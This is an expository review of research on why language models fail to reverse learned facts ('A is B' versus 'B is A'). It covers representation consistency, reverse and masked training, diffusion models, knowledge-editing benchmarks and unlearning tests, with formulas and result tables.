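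The first experiment replaced names with trainable vectors, one for each entity and each relation, so the model read and predicted concepts directly. The facts covered six pairs of inverse relations. For one group of 2,500 to 100,000 entities, the training data included every fact in both directions. For a separate group, it included each fact in only one randomly chosen direction, and the test covered the other.

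Ordinary transformers with 1 to 18 layers learned to reverse the facts, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure averages 1 divided by the position of the right answer in the model's ranking, so a model that always ranks it first scores 1. The researchers report the best score each model reached on the test questions at any point in training, which inflates the results somewhat, but not enough to account for the models' success.

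This seems to contradict the proof about the bilinear model, which also had other pairs in both orders. The difference probably comes from the token vectors, which were fixed and nearly unrelated in the proof but could change during training in Wang and Sun's models.

The researchers then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first and last name, with ten entities sharing each token. With 50,000 entities whose facts appeared in both directions, ordinary transformers scored 0.0% on reversals, whatever their depth. Since the facts had the same structure as before, something about identifying entities by name must have caused the failure. Wang and Sun propose two causes.

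One proposed cause is inconsistency between a model's representations of the same entity. When the model reads a name, it builds a representation of the entity in its lower layers. When it is about to produce the name, the representation appears in the upper layers. If training never connects the two, "Alice" as a subject and "Alice" as an answer are effectively separate entities, and the model doesn't represent a fact and its reversal as being about the same pair. This explanation is close to the influence-function study's argument about layers, but it attributes the failure to the missing connection between the two representations as well as to the weights they depend on.

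The other proposed cause is entanglement, meaning that learning about one entity disturbs what the model has stored about another. Suppose a feed-forward layer builds the representations a and b of two entities from the same value vectors, using activations α for one name and β for the other. After a training step of size η on the loss L, the representation of the first entity changes by

Δa = −η ‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η (α · β) ∂L/∂b

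The first term is the change the entity needs. The second is part of the change meant for the other entity, and its size depends on how much the activations overlap. For example, if α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), then ‖α‖² = 2 and α · β = 1, so for every two units of its own correction, the first entity also receives one unit of the other's. Similar names tend to produce overlapping activations, and the distortion builds up through the layers.

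### Designs that learned to reverse facts

Wang and Sun tested each of the two causes with a separate design. To address inconsistency, they had the model predict the representation that its own lower layers would build on reading a name, instead of the name's tokens. Training rewards the model for picking the right entity out of those in the same batch. An entity then has the same representation as a subject and as an answer. This design follows the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), Yann LeCun's proposal for models that predict abstract representations instead of raw input.

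The model could now reverse facts whose reversals it had never seen. It did worse as the network became deeper and as more entities shared each token. With 20 entities per token, the score of some deeper models fell almost to zero. The equation for entanglement predicts both effects.

The researchers tried to reduce entanglement by making the network wider, which helped only slightly. A memory layer, a very wide layer in which only a few units respond to each name, helped much more because different entities rarely share activations. Extra capacity doesn't explain the improvement, since the memory layer had almost the same number of parameters as a pair of wide ordinary layers. But adding a memory layer to a standard transformer that still predicted tokens did not improve reversal. Inconsistency is therefore the main obstacle in these experiments, and removing entanglement helps only once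 the model represents each entity consistently.

A model with both designs also did well on arithmetic puzzles that required reversing stored facts. For example, given "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", the model has to go from the value 8 back to Z. On puzzles with hundreds to thousands of such facts, it beat o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the facts in their prompts.

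Wang and Sun say that their designs leave the underlying problem far from solved. They had to know in advance where in the network the representation of an entity forms, and the design makes representations consistent only between subjects and answers. The memory layer assumes that each name refers to exactly one thing, so it would hinder learning wherever two names refer to the same person. Wang and Sun also built the designs specifically for reversal and tested them on invented facts with simple names.

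### Do models understand inverse relations?

A model might instead fail to reverse "A is the father of B" because it hasn't learned how "father" relates to "son", an explanation that involves neither gradients nor binding. Asking who Tom Cruise's mother is and then who her son is can't rule this out, because the second question changes both the order of the names and the relation.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the two changes. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on descriptions of invented people, each connected to others by relations such as father and son or friend, and each with a job. Most of the training text described groups of people with both directions of every relation. For 500 test groups, it left one direction out. If the text says "A is the father of B", these questions test different things:

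| Question | Answer | Order of the names | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of who? | B | as in training | as in training |
| Who is the son of A? | B | as in training | inverse |
| Who is the father of B? | A | reversed | as in training |

Under the best training conditions, the models correctly answered more than 95% of questions that required understanding an inverse relation, such as the one about the son. They did far worse when the names appeared in reverse order, even though those questions used the same relation as the training text. The same happened with symmetric relations such as friendship, where the reversal uses the same word. Zhu, Liu and colleagues conclude that the order of the names causes the failure.

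Models needed a lot of varied data to learn inverse relations. They were tested on completing sentences such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of", with people who did not appear in training. With 10,000 training groups, accuracy rose from 13.5% when the text described each group in one way to 95% when it used ten ways.

The models scored about 50% at best on reverse-order questions about people, well above the near-zero scores in the celebrity experiments. This may be because the training text stated thousands of other people's relations in both directions, and the models also practiced answering questions about those people. Adding more people pushed the score back towards zero, which the team attributes to the models running out of capacity to memorize names.

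The job facts provide another test because the training text stated them in both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef"). Models answered questions about jobs almost equally well in both directions. These models also decoded left to right, so left-to-right decoding alone isn't enough to produce the failure, although the team describes the problem as a bias in left-to-right decoding. The cause must lie in which predictions the models were trained to make.

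The study covers only a few simple relations in template-based text, and the team ran most settings only once. They warn that a model might complete the sentences about new people by matching words in the prompt, without understanding the relation. They did not test whether order has the same effect in pretrained models.

### Which experiment would separate the accounts

On all of these accounts, training on "A is B" doesn't directly teach a model to predict A from B, and knowing the inverse relation isn't enough to make up for this. But Wang and Sun's models that didn't have to work through names learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one direction, so failure isn't inevitable even without direct training on the reverse. The gradient argument explains why a single sentence doesn't teach its own reversal. Unlike the binding account, it doesn't explain why thousands of other reversals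 fail to teach a general rule when the model has to work through names.

Some evidence also counts against the binding account. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods that hide tokens and have the model fill them in. They found that a model learned to reverse facts only if its training made it predict the entity that the question asks for. They also found little sign that successful models used one representation of a fact for both directions. Models that use context on both sides still fail to reverse some facts. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists several proposed explanations for these failures, including the splitting of names into several tokens and how much representation forward and reverse questions share.

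Wang and Sun's successful design can't settle the disagreement, because it both made the representations of subjects and answers consistent and replaced token prediction with concept prediction. A cleaner experiment would keep ordinary next-token training and add only a penalty for differences between the representation a model forms when reading a name and the one it uses to produce that name. The training data would include many facts in both directions and the test facts in one direction only. If the model then learned to reverse the test facts, inconsistent representations would be the main cause. If it still scored near zero, it would probably need to practice predicting each answer from the reverse question, in line with the gradient argument.

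## When training teaches both directions, is the fact stored once or twice?

Several training methods let a model answer reverse questions about facts it has read in only one order. Correct answers in both directions don't show whether the model stores one record that serves both or a separate record for each. Two records seem more likely for methods that hide words and train the model to restore them, mainly because the model has to practice each direction separately. But some small models did connect the two directions, so two records are not inevitable.

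### Training on reversed text

The most direct method trains the model on each text twice, once as written and once backwards. The backward copy starts with the end of the original, so the model, which still reads from left to right, has to predict the beginning from the end. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of reversing a text. Reversing it word by word also reverses names, so "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". One alternative uses a separate program to find names and keeps their words in order. Another cuts the text into chunks of random length and reverses the order of the chunks.

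The team fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on the invented celebrities. For facts with the name first, accuracy on reverse questions rose from 0% to 89.7% with names kept intact and to 99.0% with random chunks. For facts with the description first, the model had to answer reverse questions with a whole description. Random chunks raised accuracy from 4% to 70%, but keeping names intact raised it only to 6%, because that method still reverses descriptions word by word.

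Reverse training helped less in pretraining. A model with 1.4 billion parameters was trained on 1 trillion tokens in both orders. Given a celebrity's parent, it named the celebrity within ten attempts for 10.4% of questions. A model of the same size trained on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text did so for 3.9%.

In tests on invented biographies, the link added by reverse training was narrow. A model trained on reversed biographies that kept names intact gave the full name 99.0% of the time when it had all six details about a person, but almost never when it had only the birth date. The name comes after all the details in the reversed biography, so the model had learned to produce it from the whole set. The same model could almost never give the last name alone (0.3%). A model trained on word-by-word reversals gave the last name 99.3% of the time but never the full name. Reverse training therefore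 seems to add a link from one particular cue to one particular answer, much like the forward link, and not a general record of the person.

### Predicting hidden words from both sides

Other methods keep the word order and change what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used GLM, which can be trained either to predict the next token or to fill in a hidden stretch of text from what comes before and after it. On celebrity facts stated name first, the 2-billion-parameter GLM scored 0% on reverse questions after next-token training and 88% after blank filling. Since the model and the facts were the same, the objective must account for the difference.

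Llama normally can't see later tokens, but a procedure called BICO lets it do so during fine-tuning, after which the model writes from left to right as usual. Because Llama has never processed a token ahead of its current position, BICO treats a token five places ahead as if it were five places behind. It hides 15% of the tokens and trains the model to restore them, and in half of the training steps it uses ordinary next-token prediction. Accuracy on reverse questions rose from 0% to 68.3% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama and to 71.7% for the 13-billion one. On description-first facts, BICO made the right description more probable, but the model could rarely write it exactly.

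Masked fine-tuning has a similar effect without changing how the model attends to text. In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) masked a random 5% to 95% of each document's tokens and trained the model to write out the original from the masked copy. The masked copy comes first, so when it shows the description but hides the name, the model has to produce the name from the description. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score on reverse questions about celebrities whose names came first in the training text rose from 0% to 94.9%, measured as the share of the answer's words that appeared in the reply. The model had read only one wording of each fact. Ordinary fine-tuning on 30 wordings, all with the name first, scored 0.4%.

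Two checks confirm that the gain depends on the hidden words. When the researchers replaced the masked copy with random tokens, the gain disappeared. When they masked nothing, the model also learned nothing, because it could just copy. The method also worked on 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025, where the reverse score rose from 28.2% to 93.0%. In the same study, reverse training with names kept intact scored 12.5% on the name-first celebrities, far below Golovneva and colleagues' result. The number of wordings per fact may explain the gap, but neither team tested that.

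### Why masked diffusion models suffer less

A masked diffusion model generates text by starting with only masks and filling them in over several rounds. It is trained to predict a randomly hidden share of a text's tokens from everything around them. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* compares such models with left-to-right models after fine-tuning on one direction only. On T-REx, a set of facts about real entities, the diffusion model LLaDA answered 81.5% of reverse questions, while a Llama model of the same size answered 2.8%. Another diffusion model, Dream, answered only 35.0%, possibly because its developers built it from a left-to-right model.

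The usual explanation is that hiding Alice in "Alice's husband is Bob" trains the model to predict Alice from Bob. But that leaves a gap, because in training the blank stands before Bob, and in the question "Bob's wife is ___" it stands after him. The paper fills this gap with a one-layer model, in which the score of a candidate answer A at the blank is

score(A) = Σₖ αₖ · Y(A, xₖ)

Here xₖ is the visible token at position k, and αₖ is the share of the blank's attention that goes to it. The weight Y(A, x) measures how strongly token x supports answer A. Position affects α but not Y, because modern models typically use relative position encodings, which affect attention but not the content it collects. When training hides Alice, it raises Y(Alice, Bob) and lowers Y(C, Bob) for every other candidate C. The reverse question uses the same weights, as long as the blank still attends to Bob.

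The paper also proves that a small training step on these weights helps both arrangements. Let p and p′ be the model's probabilities in the training sentence and in the reverse question, and let α and α′ be the attention that Bob receives in each. The inner product of the two gradients, taken over Bob's weights, works out as

α · α′ · [(1 − p(Alice)) · (1 − p′(Alice)) + Σ p(C) · p′(C)]

with the sum running over all candidates other than Alice. Every term is positive, so a step that lowers the training loss also lowers the loss on the reverse question.

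To test the idea, the researchers trained one-layer models on sequences in which a lowercase letter always came before its uppercase partner, then asked for the lowercase letter when the uppercase one came first. They varied only how the model encodes position. On ten-token sequences, accuracy was 11.5% with an encoding that mixes position into the content of each token. It rose to 43.1% with RoPE, the relative encoding that LLaDA and Dream use, and to 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adds a distance penalty to the attention scores. A left-to-right model scored 0%. The order of these results fits the theory, but the proofs cover a single layer, and the measurements on LLaDA and Dream show only that larger models behave consistently with them.

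The theory suggests that the fact is stored twice, because Y(Alice, Bob) and Y(Bob, Alice) are different weights. Hiding Alice strengthens one and hiding Bob strengthens the other. The model uses the same link from Bob to Alice in both word orders, but the link from Alice to Bob is separate. If deeper models work this way, masking solves the reversal curse by storing both links, and changing one would leave the other unchanged.

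### Each direction needs its own practice

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, by Coda-Forno and colleagues, examines what happens inside models that have learned to reverse facts. The training data presented most facts in both directions but the test facts only forwards, as "A > B". The researchers call A the source. A reverse question gives B and asks for A. They compared masked fine-tuning with masked language modeling, the objective used to train BERT, in which a model fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The table gives the accuracy on reverse questions.

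| Facts | Masked language modeling | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (1,000 entities, 20 relations) | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The researchers trained small models from scratch on the synthetic facts. For the other two sets, they fine-tuned BERT-Large (340 million parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 billion), so those rows compare different models as well as different methods.

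The last column comes from runs in which training hid the relation and the target (B) but never the source (A). The model saw A and B together in every example, and masked language modeling let their tokens attend to each other, yet it never answered a reverse question correctly. To answer reverse questions, the model therefore also has to be trained to produce A.

The reverse experiment gave the same result. The researchers trained a model with masked language modeling and hid A and the relation but never B, so the model practiced predicting A from B but not B from A. When they then asked the forward question, which gives A and asks for B, accuracy was 0%, even though the question used the same word order as the training text.

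These zeros are consistent with two separate records but don't prove that they exist. A model could store the pair once and still fail if training had never built a way to retrieve one of the two entities. Another test rules out the simpler possibility that the model only learns that two names belong together. If so, after reading "femp are more dangerous than glon", it should complete "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". The models never did this, so they kept track of which entity was on which side of the relation.

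### Two measurements inside the model

Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a shared record by comparing the activations inside each feed-forward layer on forward and reverse questions. In the key-value picture, these activations measure how strongly each key matched. The researchers read them at the answer slot, where the model is about to produce the missing entity.

The first measurement is cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. Averaged over 20 facts, the state for "A > …" was far from the state for "B < …" across the layers. Under masked language modeling, the state for a fact's reverse was about as far away as the state for an unrelated fact. For reference, the states for the same fact with and without its mask were much closer. The researchers would have expected the states for the two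 directions to be closer than those for unrelated facts if both directions drew on one record.

Two distant states could still be connected by a regular step, as in the well-known observation that the vector from "man" to "king" resembles the one from "woman" to "queen". The second measurement looks for such a step by subtracting one state from another:

Δ(reversal) = state(fact) − state(its reverse)
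Δ(other) = state(fact) − state(a different fact)

The researchers trained a linear classifier to distinguish the difference between a fact and its reverse from the difference between that fact and another one. The other fact shared the source, shared the relation, or was unrelated. Chance accuracy is about 50%. After masked fine-tuning, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from changes to an unrelated fact. After masked language modeling, it mainly confused reversals with changes to another fact about the same source. The researchers conclude that both methods store the reverse as an additional entry instead of deriving it from the forward one.

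### Could one record look like two?

Measuring at the answer slot weakens this inference. Just before answering, the model's state has to favor B in one case and A in the other, so the two states should differ even if the model used the same record earlier. Similarly, database queries for Alice's husband and Bob's wife can read the same row and return different columns. The two questions also start from different names, which separates the states in the lower layers. A shared record might appear only briefly in between, or at another token. Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, for instance, pointed to the last token of the subject's name, which these measurements did not cover.

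The comparisons don't solve this problem. Facts with the same source share a name in the question, and the masked and unmasked versions of a fact share an answer. Neither comparison shows how far apart two states would be if they drew on one record but had different questions and answers. The two measurements also disagree about which training method grouped facts about the same source more strongly. By distance, it was masked fine-tuning, but the researchers concluded from the classifier that it was masked language modeling.

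The researchers acknowledge that the classifier can detect only linear structure. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, give an example of what such a test could miss. They trained 27 left-to-right transformers, each with about 206 million parameters, on the relations within 1,000 invented families. The text stated every relation for half of the families and left out who was whose father or mother for the other half. Every model learned the training facts perfectly. The models trained with little weight decay all failed to infer the missing parents. Of those trained with more, some answered almost perfectly and others still failed.

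The researchers then tried to describe each relation inside the models in several ways. One was a fixed offset added to a person's vector. Another was a matrix M that scores a pair of people:

score(s, o) = sᵀ M o

Here s and o are the vectors for the two names, and the score should be high when, for example, o is the husband of s. In the models that could infer the missing parents, matrices fitted on some families identified relations in other families with over 95% accuracy in the middle layers. Guessing within the family would give 33%. Fixed offsets worked only for husband and wife.

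A matrix of this kind can serve both directions. Since sᵀ M o equals oᵀ Mᵀ s, transposing the matrix for "husband" should give the matrix for "wife", and in these models it did. The fact is stored once and can be read in either direction, with no constant step from a fact to its reverse. The classifier looked for a somewhat different kind of step, between whole facts instead of people, but it could miss a matrix-based reversal for the same reason.

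### Changing one direction and checking the other

Kim and colleagues also ran a test on families whose relations the training text had stated in full, so every model had already learned both directions. In each of 50 trials, they briefly trained the feed-forward output weights of a single layer to change one fact, giving A a new husband B′ from the same family. They then checked the facts that should follow, such as that A is the wife of B′ and that B′ is the father of A's children.

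The edit succeeded almost every time in both kinds of model. The related facts usually changed too in models with the matrix structure, but almost never in models without it. Two models can therefore give the same correct answers in both directions even though the answers are linked in only one of them. Across the models, the accuracy of the fitted matrices explained 94% of the variation in how far edits spread to related facts.

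That correlation doesn't prove that the matrix structure made the edits carry over, because the models also differed in weight decay and possibly in other ways. The task was easier than reversing an isolated fact. Each training document listed one family's facts in random order, so the model often had to write a father's name after seeing his child's. Every question also included the family's shared surname, which narrowed the answer to ten people. It is unknown whether large pretrained models form a similar structure.

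Neither study edited a model trained by hiding words, so that experiment is still needed. A researcher could take a fact that such a model answers in both directions, such as "Alice's husband is Bob", and train the model to name Dan as Alice's husband without training it on the reverse question. When asked who Bob's wife is, the model should stop answering "Alice" if it holds one record, but still answer "Alice" if it holds two. Since an edit can miss a shared record, the experiment should try several layers and editing methods. It should also include the family models in which edits did spread, to confirm that the procedure can detect a shared record.

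Copying internal states between questions would test the same point without changing any weights. The researcher would take the model's state while it answers who Alice's husband is, and insert it while the model answers who Carl's wife is. If the state contained the whole couple, it could push the answer towards Alice. If it contained only Bob's name, it could push the answer towards Bob, but not towards Alice unless a trace of her name remained from the first question. Repeating this at each token and layer would also show whether a shared record exists before the answer slot.

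## Does changing or deleting a fact in one direction change it in the other?

Editing a fact in one direction almost never changes a left-to-right model's answer to the reverse question. The same was true of two models that read text in both directions, until researchers edited the reverse fact into the weights too. Evidence on deletion is scarce, and in the closest test the outcome depended on the deletion method. These results don't directly show how many copies of a fact a model stores, because the edit may not imply everything the model needs to answer the reverse question.

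### Paris, capital of England

*Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduces BAKE (Bidirectional Assessment for Knowledge Editing), a benchmark built from Wikidata, a public database of fact triples. Each item replaces a fact with a deliberately false one. In the paper's example, the researchers change (Paris, capital of, France) to (Paris, capital of, England). They then run the usual checks that the model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "England", does the same for rewordings, and still places the Palace of Versailles in France.

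BAKE adds two tests of the reverse direction. After the edit, the model should answer "What is the capital of England?" with "Paris" instead of "London", and "Whether the capital of England is Paris?" with "yes" instead of "no".

The choice of test depends on how many subjects and objects a relation can connect:

- One-to-one: a country has one capital, and a capital belongs to one country.
- One-to-many: Apple developed many products, but each product has one developer.
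- Many-to-one: *The Trial* has one author, but Kafka wrote many books.
- Many-to-many: an actor appears in many films, and a film has many actors.

The team used both tests on 4,694 edits to one-to-one and one-to-many relations, because the reverse question has a single answer. They used only the yes/no test on 3,184 edits to many-to-one and many-to-many relations, because the reverse question can have many correct answers, as with "Kafka has written".

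The researchers kept an item with an open reverse question only if the unedited model ranked the old answer (London) above the new one (Paris). Unedited models therefore score zero on these questions, so any higher score must come from the edit.

The study tested nine editing methods on six models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. The table gives percentage scores for six of the methods on LLaMA-3 8B.

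| Method | What it changes | Edited prompt | Reverse question | Reverse yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | one layer, by ordinary training | 96.41 | 0.26 | 9.37 |
| MEMIT | several middle layers | 97.72 | 0.19 | 28.88 |
| ROME | one middle layer | 98.69 | 0.24 | 34.86 |
| AlphaEdit | middle layers, avoiding directions that existing knowledge uses | 98.45 | 0.88 | 30.24 |
| WISE | a separate memory beside the original weights | 98.58 | 4.08 | 41.22 |
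| IKE | only the prompt | 97.99 | 51.78 | 76.83 |

Larger models did no better. ROME scored 3.56% on reverse questions with GPT-2 XL, the smallest model, and 0.31% with LLaMA-2 13B, the largest. BIRD, an editing method that adds objectives for both directions, scored only slightly higher than ROME on GPT-J (2.90% versus 2.80%), according to published scores collected in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*.

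An edit might make the new answer more likely without making it overtake the old one, so Xu and colleagues measured the probabilities of both answers to the reverse questions. With most methods, the new answer, "Paris", became no more probable than before the edit, and sometimes less. The old answer, "London", kept almost the same probability with every method, including IKE, which succeeded by making "Paris" more likely. Xu and colleagues conclude that the weights encode the association in one direction, and that the failure is more than a problem of recall. Calderon and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about facts from pretraining, but a model may have read those facts in both orders many times, whereas an edit writes a fact once.

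The gap also appeared when the team edited definitions of concepts instead of facts about people and places. They replaced the definitions in 902 items with false ones and tested the reverse direction with yes/no questions. With ROME, LLaMA-3 8B learned 98.08% of the new definitions but answered only 36.58% of the reverse questions correctly.

### Why the prompt gets only halfway

IKE's 51.78% is far higher than the other methods' scores, but low for a fact that is in the prompt. GPT-3 reversed facts about invented celebrities almost perfectly when those facts were in the prompt, probably because it had not already learned conflicting facts about those celebrities.

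Xu and colleagues classified LLaMA-3's replies to the first 1,000 reverse questions after editing with IKE. Nearly half gave the new answer, most of the rest gave the old one, and some were irrelevant. In one case, the edit made Hoagy Carmichael the songwriter of "Tainted Love", and the model repeated this in the forward direction. But when asked who wrote the song, it named Ed Cobb, the real songwriter.

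BAKE therefore requires the model to reverse the new fact and to rank the result above an answer it has already learned. The filter makes the second requirement harder to meet, because it keeps only items for which the model already ranks the old answer higher.

Putting examples in the prompt also helped models that ROME or MEMIT had edited, but those models still did worse on reverse questions than a model edited with IKE alone. Xu and colleagues suspect that changing the weights damages a model's ability to use its prompt.

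### What an edit logically implies

Berglund and colleagues call a statement and its reversal logically equivalent, which is right for a single triple. But "What is the capital of England?" asks for more than this equivalence, because the model also has a fact about London. Answering "Paris" requires a rule that a country has only one capital:

if r(s, o) and r(s′, o), then s = s′

Here r is the relation "capital of", s and s′ are cities, and o is a country. The new fact about Paris, the old fact about London and this rule can't all be true. BAKE's expected answer follows if the new fact cancels the old one, even though nobody edited the fact about London. This is a sensible convention, but a model that keeps answering "London" may have reversed the new fact and only failed to cancel the old one.

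Some of BAKE's items don't satisfy the rule. One edit changes Hazel Hawke's spouse from the Australian prime minister Bob Hawke to Norodom Sihanouk, the late king of Cambodia. When the model is asked the reverse, whose spouse Sihanouk is, the expected answer is "Hazel Hawke". But Sihanouk had several wives, so a model can name another of them without contradicting the edit. Another item makes Yates Center, a small town in Kansas, the capital of the West Midlands in England. The expected completion of "Yates Center is the capital of" is then the West Midlands, although the edit doesn't imply that the town has stopped being the seat of its own county.

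Yes/no questions avoid this problem. If Hazel Hawke's spouse is Sihanouk, he is the spouse of Hazel Hawke, however many other wives he has. But these questions are a weaker test of direction because they contain both names, so the model can work forwards, for example from "Paris" to "England". The multiple-choice tests of the reversal curse have the same weakness. This could explain much of the gap between ROME's 0.24% on open questions and its 34.86% on yes/no questions.

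The yes/no scores also lack a reliable baseline. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* notes that Xu and colleagues filtered items by the answer to the open question, which doesn't guarantee that an unedited model would answer "no" to the yes/no version. It also reports that its two unedited diffusion models answered "yes" to 30.59% and 18.15% of BAKE's yes/no questions. AlphaEdit's 30.24% on LLaMA-3 could therefore include many "yes" answers that the edit didn't cause. Fine-tuned LLaMA-3 answered "yes" only 9.37% of the time, which suggests a lower baseline for that model, but editing may change how readily a model says yes.

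"What is the capital of France?" would be a fairer test of storage. The edit replaced France with England in the fact about Paris, so the model should stop answering "Paris", and no fact about London interferes with that change. The edit should affect this answer if the model stored the link between Paris and France only once, but the model should still answer "Paris" if it also stored a reverse copy.

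BAKE doesn't include this test, because its reverse questions start from the new object (England), never the old one. The test would also suit only some relations. For example, making Apple the developer of Windows doesn't imply that Apple didn't develop the iPhone.

Even without this test, BAKE's low scores are evidence against a single record used in both directions. Editing such a record should have made "Paris" at least somewhat more likely as the capital of England, even if "London" remained more likely. The probability measurements show no such increase for most methods.

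### Editing models that read both ways

Left-to-right models might fail these tests simply because of how they process text. A masked diffusion model can fill in a blank using the words on either side, so it can complete both "Paris is the capital of ___" and "___ is the capital of England". *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* reports what happens when researchers edit only one of these directions in LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion).

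The researchers first located the step at which LLaDA looks up a fact. They used causal tracing, but masked the subject's name instead of adding noise to it. Restoring layers 0 to 8 at the name's position recovered about 94% of the lost probability of the answer. The attention step in layer 0 recovered only 24% on its own, and the feed-forward steps in layers 1 to 8 recovered 78%. Together they accounted for nearly all of the effect.

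The researchers then restricted layer 0 so that the subject's name could attend only to the words expressing the relation, and 84% of that layer's attention effect remained. The key that looks up the fact therefore combines the visible name with the wording of the relation. The same thing happened at the object's position when they hid the subject and left the object visible. So a forward question and its reverse produce different keys, even in a model that can see the whole sentence.

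An edit works only for questions whose keys resemble the one it was written for. Suppose k is the key used for the edit and q is the key from a later question. The fraction of the edit that the question activates is

α(q) = (kᵀ C⁻¹ q) / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k)

The matrix C describes the keys that ordinary text produces, and it reduces the influence of directions that many texts share. If C is left out, the edit key (1, 1, 0) and the question key (0, 1, 1) overlap in one of the edit key's two active entries, so α is 0.5. A question key identical to the edit key gives an α of 1, and an unrelated key with no overlap gives 0.

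In LLaDA, across 1,000 BAKE edits, this fraction averaged about 0.6 for reworded forward questions after a forward edit, but only 0.08 for reverse questions. Writing a reverse key as well raised the average for reverse questions to 0.56.

The next table shows how the edits affected the answers, in percent. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the model gave it a higher probability than the alternative, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those for LLaMA-3.

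| Edit | LLaDA, reverse question | LLaDA, reverse yes/no | Dream, reverse question | Dream, reverse yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.35 | 30.59 | 20.26 | 18.15 |
| Forward only | 22.52 | 38.88 | 20.13 | 32.13 |
| Forward and reverse | 42.03 | 41.03 | 72.97 | 44.12 |
| Both, with masked views | 63.24 | 55.60 | 83.57 | 55.75 |

The forward-only edit worked on its own prompt about 95% of the time in both models, but scores on the open reverse questions stayed at the unedited baseline. Yes/no scores rose by 8 points on LLaDA and 14 on Dream. Yes/no questions include the subject's name, so they may partly measure the forward link, which would explain the increase.

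To add the fact in the reverse direction, the researchers put the new object into the sentence, hid the subject, and fitted another value that made the model fill in the subject. They edited the weights twice, though the information still came from one sentence. Scores on the open reverse questions rose by 20 points on LLaDA and 53 on Dream.

The remaining gain came from what the team calls masked views, which are versions of the same sentence. Some hide 40% or 70% of the relation's words at random, and others add text around the sentence. For each direction, the team fitted a single value that had to work for all the views, so that the edit would depend less on exact wording. This added 21.2 points on LLaDA and 10.6 on Dream. The number of views doesn't explain the gain, because LLaDA scored 63.81% with masked views even when the team used no more views than in the simpler edit. The team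 had chosen the token position for the edits using these LLaDA items, but the score on 1,000 other edits was nearly as high, at 61.0%.

These results fit the view of Coda-Forno and colleagues that masked training stores the two directions as separate entries. However, successfully writing two entries doesn't prove that the model originally stored its facts that way. The study used BAKE's reverse questions, so it doesn't show whether a forward edit also removes the old reverse answer. Edits do sometimes transfer between directions, as Kim and colleagues showed by editing their models of invented families.

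### Deleting in one direction

Deletion avoids the problem of competing facts because no new answer has to displace an old one. If a model has lost the link between Paris and France, it should not be able to recall either name from the other. But few researchers have deleted a fact in one direction and then tested the other.

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, which introduced a benchmark called SUITE. They tried to make models forget four topics, such as the 1986 Challenger disaster, and wrote 25 facts for each. A direct question names the topic and has a detail as its answer, as in "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" The reverse question gives the detail and has the topic as its answer, as in "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?"

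In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget the Challenger facts using only direct questions, while also training it on facts about other space missions that it should keep. They tested every fact in many wordings and counted it as remembered if any reply revealed it. The table gives the percentage of facts the model still revealed, and the last column gives its accuracy on facts it should have kept.

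| Deletion method | Direct questions | Reverse questions | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 100 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 8 | 23.8 |
| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 45.7 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 47.1 |
| NPO | 16 | 92 | 40.8 |
| PDU | 12 | 92 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 46.9 |

With NPO, PDU and RMU, the model still output almost every fact when asked in reverse, but with the other three methods it output very few. All six methods were applied to the same starting model, so the difference must come from the methods and not from how the model had stored the facts.

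RMU pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction when it processes text about the forbidden topic. In this experiment, that effect seems to have become tied to the word "Challenger". The model produced gibberish for all ten harmless questions that contained the word, including ones unrelated to the shuttle. When the team wrote "challenger" in lowercase, the replies looked normal again. The reverse question doesn't contain the word, so it didn't trigger the effect. The reverse answers may therefore have survived because RMU blocked only one way of reaching the facts.

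Low scores on reverse questions are also hard to interpret. GradDiff, which makes the old answers less likely while training on the facts to keep, cut accuracy on the facts to keep by more than half. JensUn and JensUn++, which train the model to refuse, preserved other knowledge much better. But all three methods reduced accuracy on other questions about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, from 44% to zero. The model may have stopped answering anything close to the topic, which would suppress reverse answers even if it stored them separately.

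The reverse questions also contain clues that a successful deletion would not remove. Challenger was the only space shuttle to break apart during launch, so a model that had forgotten the figure of 73 seconds could still name the shuttle. The answer to every reverse question is the topic, which makes guessing easier.

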